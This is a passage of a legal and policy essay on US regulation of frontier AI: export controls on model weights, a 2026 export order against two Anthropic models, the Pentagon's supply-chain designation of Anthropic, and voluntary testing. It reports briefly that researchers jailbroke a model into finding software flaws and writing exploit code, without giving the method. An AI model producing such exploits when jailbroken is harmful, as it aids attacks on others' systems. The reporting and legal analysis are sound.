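The Bureau of Industry and Security published the first US export control on model weights on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091, which applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. Exporting those weights to any country would require a licence, with an exception for many companies based in 18 allied places, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan.

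The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and strengthen foreign armies. It focused on weights because model designs are often public or fairly easy to copy, while weights take enormous computing power to produce and a thief can send them anywhere in an instant. The bureau hoped that slowing the spread of models would give people time to understand each generation before the next one went abroad.

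Two extensions made the control harder to avoid. Faegre Drinker describes one, a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain things companies make abroad with American technology. The other is a warning, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, that American cloud companies should be alert when a customer with a foreign parent trains a model large enough to fall under 4E091.

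Open-weight models were exempt from the controls. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* summarises the exemption as covering models whose weights are freely available to the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the exemption followed its general practice, and cited a 2024 Commerce Department report that had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights.

The exemption removed nearly all of the rule's exposure to free-speech challenges. A company that keeps its weights secret can hardly claim that copying them to a server in Brazil communicates anything to the public. The rule also placed no new limits on foreigners who use a model through an app, so they could still read all of its output. Even a court in the Sixth Circuit would probably have applied rational-basis review.

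A developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights to the whole world, which considerably weakened the rule as a safety measure. The rule relied on companies having commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* explains that officials had instructions not to enforce it, but that the regulations had not changed because the formal notice had yet to appear. The administration promised a replacement without saying when it would come or what it would contain. In June 2026, it used its export powers against two Anthropic models.

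### How the wording changes the result

A legislature that wanted to revive the control might write:

> No person shall make the weights of a covered model available to a foreign person without a licence.

Anyone who posts weights online makes them available to foreigners, so this would also ban open release to Americans. A website can screen downloads by location, as Defense Distributed does to exclude unlicensed people in New Jersey, but the first American to download the file could repost it. The clause would also keep many foreign engineers at American companies from working on their own employer's model. A narrower version avoids both problems:

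> No person shall transfer the unpublished weights of a covered model to a recipient outside the United States without a licence. Making weights available to the public is not a transfer.

A court would probably apply rational-basis review to this version. But a foreign army could use any model an American developer chose to publish, and a foreign employee could still memorise a method and take it home.

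### Open weights in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the debate in Washington was largely about models coming in from China. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese companies that release open weights. A White House official accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of building Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model, partly by training it on another model's answers, a technique called distillation.

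In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List. SiliconANGLE reported that this would effectively have stopped American companies from using the Chinese companies' models without a licence. But the list mainly restricts what people send to listed companies, and an American who downloads a model from a public website may not be sending the developer anything.

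Sanctions could restrict downloads more directly, but Americans could then claim a right to receive foreign material, as in *Lamont*. Congress has also barred presidents from using their main sanctions law to block the import of "informational materials", an exception that helped TikTok defeat an earlier ban in 2020. Whether weights count as informational materials is about as unsettled as whether they are speech. A ban on using particular Chinese models in power stations or military systems would be much easier to defend, though the public could still download those models.

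American companies mostly opposed broad restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July signed by companies including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, argues that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and help defenders find security flaws. The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them. It makes no free-speech argument, so a bill to restrict open release would face strong economic opposition in Congress before a court considered whether weights are speech.

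Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban. According to SiliconANGLE, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to control chip exports, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for powerful models, whether open or closed. The testing proposal would be the hardest of these to defend in court if a failed test blocked publication, because developers would then effectively need a licence to release a model.

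### Controlling chips instead

A chip is a physical object, and an exporter has no speech claim over one under *Junger* or any other code case. The Bureau of Industry and Security has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the 2025 rule would have extended the licence requirement worldwide. Officials decide which chips need a licence using a performance score, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800.

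An inspector can check that number and count the chips in a shipment without knowing what anyone will train on them. The objection that restricting chips burdens speech, as a tax on ink and paper burdens the press, is weak here because the control covers chips used for weather forecasting and weapons design as well as chatbots. A court would therefore probably apply rational-basis review.

Chip controls work slowly, and companies find ways around them. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Companies can also rent computing power abroad or find ways to train a model with fewer chips. Running an open-weight model takes far less hardware than training it, so chip controls are least effective at keeping foreign groups from using models they can download.

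## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The 2025 control on closed weights would still have let people everywhere use American models through an app. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same body of law to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models at all, and within hours Americans lost access too. The order was formally a trade restriction, but it withdrew a product that people use to read and write.

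### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and foreigners in the United States, except permanent residents.

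Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Checking would have been difficult even with time to prepare. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests come from other companies' software, which foreign employees may be using.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that a nationality rule would have that effect. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. This supports Transformer's reading, because a ban on foreigners alone would not have protected those systems from American hackers.

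### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, put staff and computing power into joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

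Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion was a good plaintiff because the order itself barred those developers, so the government could not blame their loss of access on Anthropic's decision to shut out everyone.

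Legion dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* did not settle whether the order was lawful. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models (S&P Global, 2026).

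### "Is informed" letters

Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific parties in China. Public rules often follow. Kessler said that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

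Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick had cited two legal provisions:

- A Commerce regulation lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a licence requirement for every foreigner unprecedented. A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not explain why a Canadian writing legal software needed a licence.

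The 2018 Act fits better because the power it grants is not limited to those countries, but it requires the government to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process that includes public comment. A challenger could question whether officials followed that process for Fable 5.

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. Lutnick did not identify what Anthropic's models were needed for. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

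Even if a model qualifies, the government must show that someone exported it. For a foreigner inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of the technology to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model does not meet this requirement, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. For a user abroad, the government would have to show that Anthropic sent the model out of the country, but the weights had stayed on the company's servers.

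The bureau's treatment of cloud services also favours Anthropic's customers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about existing law.

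The essay also compares a model to object code. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. But the comparison helps only with users in the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

The order had a stronger legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the model weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export law, but warns that barring those employees could remove some of the people needed to fix the problem.

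### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. thezvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. But most users never try it, and the risk would justify limits on bulk questioning and checks for fake accounts much more easily than a ban on everyone who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident.

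Another possible reply is that an individual answer can be technology. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be information needed to develop that tool, and the user would certainly have received it. Rozenshtein thinks this argument can be made. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items that the models' answers would help someone develop.

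This reply would strengthen the government's argument under export law but weaken its First Amendment argument, because the need for a licence would then depend on the content of the model's output.

Legion probably had the better statutory argument for ordinary users. Since 2024, courts have interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, although judges are often cautious about national security. A ruling for Legion on the statute would have let the court avoid the First Amendment question. Congress could reverse such a ruling by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but that would not resolve a constitutional objection.

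### Did the order suppress speech?

EFF, which helped bring the encryption cases of the 1990s, argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. It objected that officials had acted without clear standards and had restricted these models but not similar ones.

EFF has a good point about standards, but the encryption cases are an awkward precedent because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code, whereas Anthropic kept its code secret and sold access to the model's answers. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who supports First Amendment lawsuits about access to AI, also thinks lawyers must move beyond the slogan "code is speech".

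Users have a stronger claim. Foreigners living in the United States generally have First Amendment rights, though foreign organisations abroad do not, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020. Americans can also claim a right to read. The government would say that the order never barred Americans and that Anthropic chose to block their access. A court could respond by looking at the order's inevitable effect, as the Supreme Court did in *Grosjean*, the newspaper-tax case, especially if officials knew that Anthropic could not check nationality.

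The blogger thezvi warns supporters of these suits that winning could backfire. If courts stopped the government from controlling how people use powerful models, he expects it would try to stop companies from training them.

Legion also argued that the order suppressed "informational materials". The phrase comes from the Berman Amendment, which TikTok used in 2020. The amendment exempts books, films and similar works from the main sanctions law, whether they are entering or leaving the country. The argument has two weaknesses. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exception. The Treasury Department also reads the exception as covering only works that already exist, and a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks for it.

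Commerce's own rules exclude published software, but that exclusion does not fit well either, because the public could use Fable 5 but nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could copy it or pass it on.

### The case for the government

According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". If that was accurate, attackers could have used it before a public rule was issued. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". Courts give weight to officials' predictions about national security, as they did in *Holder* and *TikTok*.

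Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would have accomplished little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could repeat the comparison.

Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risk. A judge would have wanted to see that evaluation. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, is responsible for this kind of assessment, but Ball said the centre had been under a stop-work order for most of the episode.

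### The order under the six questions

| Question | The June order |
|---|---|
| Act or message? | Mixed. Giving a foreigner access triggered the duty, but access mostly means receiving answers |
| Can an inspector find a breach without reading outputs? | Yes, by checking who has access |
| Where does the harm come from? | From break-ins, after someone uses a flaw or exploit code that the model supplied |
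| Before or after release, and who decides? | Three days after release. Commerce decided, and further access needed its permission |
| Must the developer say something? | No, apart from what a licence application requires |
| General, or singling out speakers? | It named two models from one company |

The order looks most like a regulation of conduct on the second question, but the way it ended suggests a regulation of expression. Anthropic got the controls lifted after it changed which requests Fable 5 would answer, an option TikTok did not have. The government could reply that Anthropic had repaired a security flaw, and *Corley* supports treating exploit code according to what it does to a computer.

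After *TikTok*, an order is not necessarily invalid because it names one company, but officials would have to explain why it did not cover comparable models. Challengers would also cite the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic. A federal judge found unlawful retaliation in that dispute in August, but a divided D.C. Circuit panel later sided with the Pentagon.

If a court accepted that the aim was to prevent break-ins, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The order might survive that review as a stopgap for a few days. The full two and a half weeks would be much harder to defend, because the order also blocked essays, translations and everything else people used Fable 5 for. Officials could have asked a court to order only the hacking functions blocked.

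The order fails as a permit system on several points. Officials had published no standard for deciding which models need a licence, so the order would fail even the lenient test for park permits in *Thomas*. It had no end date. Commerce's rules allow up to 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president, longer than the 74 days the Supreme Court tolerated for imports. The company had to seek permission, and officials did not have to prove anything to a judge. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so challengers can argue only that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

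### A lawful power to suspend a model

Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A statute that avoided the problems of the June order could say:

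> (a) The Secretary may order a developer to suspend a capability of a deployed model if government tests show that it enables break-ins at a rate above both published limits and what models available three months earlier could achieve. (b) The order shall state the test results and the change that would end the suspension. It shall restrict no more of the model than necessary and shall not depend on users' nationality. (c) The order expires after 72 hours unless the Secretary asks a court to extend it. It also expires if the court does not rule within 14 days. The Secretary bears the burden of proof. (d) The Secretary shall publish the order within 72 hours, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

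A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to this power, and the government would have a reasonable chance of defending it. The comparison with older models keeps officials from suspending a product for something attackers can already do elsewhere. The June order would have failed that condition on Anthropic's evidence, though it might have met it on Sacks's account.

Hoefer doubts that agencies know enough about the world's models to make this comparison reliably. A simpler rule would let officials suspend any model with a dangerous ability, even if comparable models remain available. That rule would be easier to administer and might help officials catch a threat sooner. But it could cover nearly every frontier model, and the government would struggle to show that suspending one of them reduces the danger.

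The deadlines also create a safety risk. If testers need a week to confirm a jailbreak, attackers can use it during that week, so the testing agency would need access to models before release. As with the licensing clause, a separate section would need to cover help with biological weapons.

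## Using government contracts and informal pressure

Officials can influence a developer without a new law or an export order. A federal agency may choose which AI models it buys and on what terms, and an official may ask a company to delay a release. Both routes are quick because neither needs a vote in Congress or a period of public comment. Courts can still intervene under the First Amendment when officials use contracts or threats to control what a company says, even though no company has to sell to the government or grant its requests.

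### Limits on contract terms

The government may decide what its own money pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that kept federally funded family-planning projects from advising patients about abortion. The organisations running those projects could still give the advice elsewhere, with other money.

Congress required most groups that received federal money for fighting HIV abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Agency for International Development v. AOSI* (2013). A group that adopted the policy could not disavow it when spending its own money, so Congress was controlling speech outside the programme. Lawyers call such a term an unconstitutional condition because it offers a benefit only to those who give up a constitutional right.

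Contractors also have some protection for their opinions. Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a Kansas county, and its commissioners ended his contract after he repeatedly criticised them. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that he could sue for retaliation, but that judges must weigh his speech against the county's interests as a customer. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

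### Three contract clauses

Suppose an agency wants to buy a chatbot for its staff. It could start with a security standard:

> The vendor shall keep the weights of every model it supplies to the agency on dedicated devices, and shall let the agency test each new version before installing it.

This clause doesn't restrict speech, so a First Amendment challenge would almost certainly fail. But the clause protects only what the agency buys. A vendor that builds a separate model for the government could guard its public model less carefully, and a developer that doesn't want federal business can ignore the standard.

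The second kind of clause requires a viewpoint in the model's answers. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its model's standing instructions or test results. A vendor that breaches the contract and does not fix the problem may have to pay for the model's removal. Guidance issued by the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 relies heavily on paperwork, such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a way for users to report bad answers.

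The order's neutrality rule would probably be unconstitutional as a general law for chatbots, because it singles out one set of ideas. It is much more likely to be constitutional as a purchasing rule, because an agency that uses a chatbot to draft its own letters is choosing its own words, and *Rust* lets it pay for the message it wants. The order also says that government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

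The government has a weaker case for requiring a viewpoint when it pays for a chatbot that speaks for someone else. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on the arguments that federally funded lawyers could make for poor clients. Limiting the arguments of a chatbot that helps people appeal benefits decisions would raise a similar problem. An agency could avoid the dispute by asking only for accuracy on its own tasks, such as answering 95% of a set of eligibility questions correctly. This would not weaken frontier safety, because requiring a viewpoint does not make a model harder to steal or misuse.

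The third clause reaches the vendor's other customers:

> The vendor shall not offer any customer a model that answers questions about growing pathogens.

If a model's answers are protected speech, this term raises the problem from *AOSI*, because the agency is using one purchase to control what the company tells everyone. The agency could instead require the vendor to guard all its weights to the same standard, including those of models it sells elsewhere. That requirement also reaches beyond the contract, but free-speech rights don't protect poor security. The public would lose the pathogen filter, however, and the agency would still need statutory power to impose a company-wide term.

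### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

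On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which forced it to sue in two courts.

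Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in the California case on 26 March. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech.

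Lin relied partly on the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the four-page memorandum supporting the designation said the risk had grown as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had raised no supply-chain concern during two years of using Claude under similar restrictions. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

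The government's security argument also changed during the case. The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

The government asked Lin to apply the balancing test from *Umbehr*. She refused because a ban on other companies' private dealings with Anthropic went well beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would lose under that test too. She also found that officials had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had misused the statute. Her ruling still allows the department to buy AI from another company.

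FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, went further in a brief filed jointly with EFF, the Cato Institute and others. It argued that Claude's safeguards are themselves Anthropic's expression, so the Pentagon was demanding that the company change its message. Lin did not rule on that argument. Supporters of AI safety laws should be wary of it, because a developer could also use it to refuse safeguards that a legislature requires.

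### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In April, three judges declined to suspend the designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they thought one company's financial losses mattered less than the military's control over its AI supply during a war.

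The same judges upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. He also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

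The two statutes define the risk differently, which explains part of the disagreement.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes: the law concerns sabotage and subversion | No: training restrictions into a model can count as "manipulating" it |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on business with military contractors | The designation |
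| Why officials acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" to cover what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends this view on practical grounds, arguing that a vendor that can withhold or limit critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

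The rulings are partly compatible. A buyer may reject a vendor that refuses an important term, and the term was not invented for Anthropic, since Hegseth had ordered the department in January to put "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts. That explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why a company that supplies the army with boots should have to stop using Claude in its accounts office. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing on that last point. But the courts disagree about motive, since both designations came out of the same dispute on the same day.

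The D.C. Circuit's decision also gives developers a reason to remove safeguards from models they sell to the government. Congress could amend the 2018 Act:

> A usage restriction that a supplier has disclosed to the agency in writing is not, by itself, a supply chain risk. Nothing in this section requires an agency to buy a product.

Hidden restrictions would still count. The drawback is that the department would have less power to remove a restricted model from its contractors' work, where a refusal could leave a weapon system without software it needs.

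### Where the cases stand

Anthropic's win in California has not restored its military business. The injunction stands, but the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force for defence contracts, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that one win was enough for the government. MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation* reported in the summer that the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers and set a removal deadline of 29 September.

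Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. He pointed to three major cases since 2018, a small sample, in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

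### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may criticise a company, warn the public about its product and ask it to change, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating and mentioned its power to recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the titles. The commission could not ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

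*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure on a speaker's business partners. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about insurance violations by Lloyd's of London if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. To distinguish coercion from persuasion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, how the company understood the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, so a company may win on the question of coercion and still recover no damages.

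A user who sues because they think the government made a chatbot more cautious would also have to show that officials caused the change. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to delete posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had already been removing similar posts for their own reasons, and the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the deletions or would probably cause more.

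### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their major models before and after release. Like voluntary disclosure, testing by agreement raises almost no free-speech issue if a company can refuse without penalty.

Two weeks after the June export order, OpenAI said publicly that it was limiting its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request. That statement is some of the evidence of causation that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked, though a request does not prove there was a threat.

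The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, but the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise to customers as a deceptive practice.

The table applies the considerations from *Vullo*, with a fifth row for what the officials wanted.

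| | Lloyd's, as the NRA alleged | GPT-5.6 | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | An offer of leniency | A request, by OpenAI's account | A voluntary promise, which Trump called "morally binding" |
| Power over the company | Vullo could investigate and fine it | Commerce had just restricted a rival's models | Officials control exports and federal purchases |
| The company's reaction | It agreed to stop insuring gun groups | It complied, and its chief executive called the limit "bad news" | Six companies signed |
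| Stated consequence of refusing | Enforcement of insurance law | None made public | None in law |
| Aim | To weaken a group's advocacy | To delay public access to a model | To improve companies' oversight |

The accord carries little free-speech risk because having an auditor or a board committee does not change what a model says. Even a company that signed reluctantly would struggle to identify any speech it had lost. The risk would be greater if officials used the accord to demand different answers from a chatbot. The GPT-5.6 request carries more risk than the accord because it kept most of the public from using the model. A court would want to know what officials said in private.

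### Licensing without procedure?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The administration finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, whereas a formal licensing law would at least need standards, deadlines and review by a judge. Without public rules, the think tank warns, officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release.

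The best argument for voluntary terms is that they are the least burdensome tool available. A company can leave, no one pays a fine, and testers can change their methods in a week instead of waiting months for a new rule. Officials also approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 after only 12 days, within the 14 days that the model licensing clause above would allow an agency.

Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on what happens to a company that refuses. If David Sacks is right that Anthropic refused an official request before the June export order, other developers had good reason afterwards to treat a request as an instruction. Testing on its own deserves the description "voluntary", but a request to hold back a model no longer clearly does. Congress could restore the difference:

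> (a) An agency may not penalise a developer for refusing a test or a request to delay a release, but it may decline to buy an untested model. (b) A request to delay a release must be in writing, state a technical reason and expire after 14 days. (c) The agency must publish the request within 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

A court would have little reason to find coercion under this rule. Its serious drawback for safety is that a reckless developer could refuse every request. Officials who found a real danger would then need a separate legal power to act, such as the power to seek a court order suspending the dangerous capability.

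### The antitrust suit

Voluntary restraint carries another legal risk, unrelated to speech. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 21 September 2026) reports that a new suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paid subscribers. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. A company that pauses on its own does not break that rule, so the plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement.

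A good motive may not help the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Encouragement from officials is also a weak defence, because the Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' informal approval of a price-fixing scheme gave the oil companies no immunity.

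Separate promises to hire auditors, like those in the accord, create much less antitrust risk than an agreement to pause on a shared date. Congress could exempt specific kinds of cooperation from antitrust law, such as warning competitors about a jailbreak. Exempting joint pauses would do more for safety if the danger is real, but it would also let the leading companies agree to delay better products.

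## How frontier bills were redrafted and what opponents attacked

If the earlier sections sort these measures correctly, opponents should use free-speech arguments mainly against limits on release, rules on outputs and duties to state opinions, and seldom against security duties, private audits or whistleblower protection. California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) is a good test because it combined most of these measures. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

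SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Rinehart (2024), in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, counted 10 major revisions to the bill, so some critics attacked wording that was later removed.

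### Limits on release

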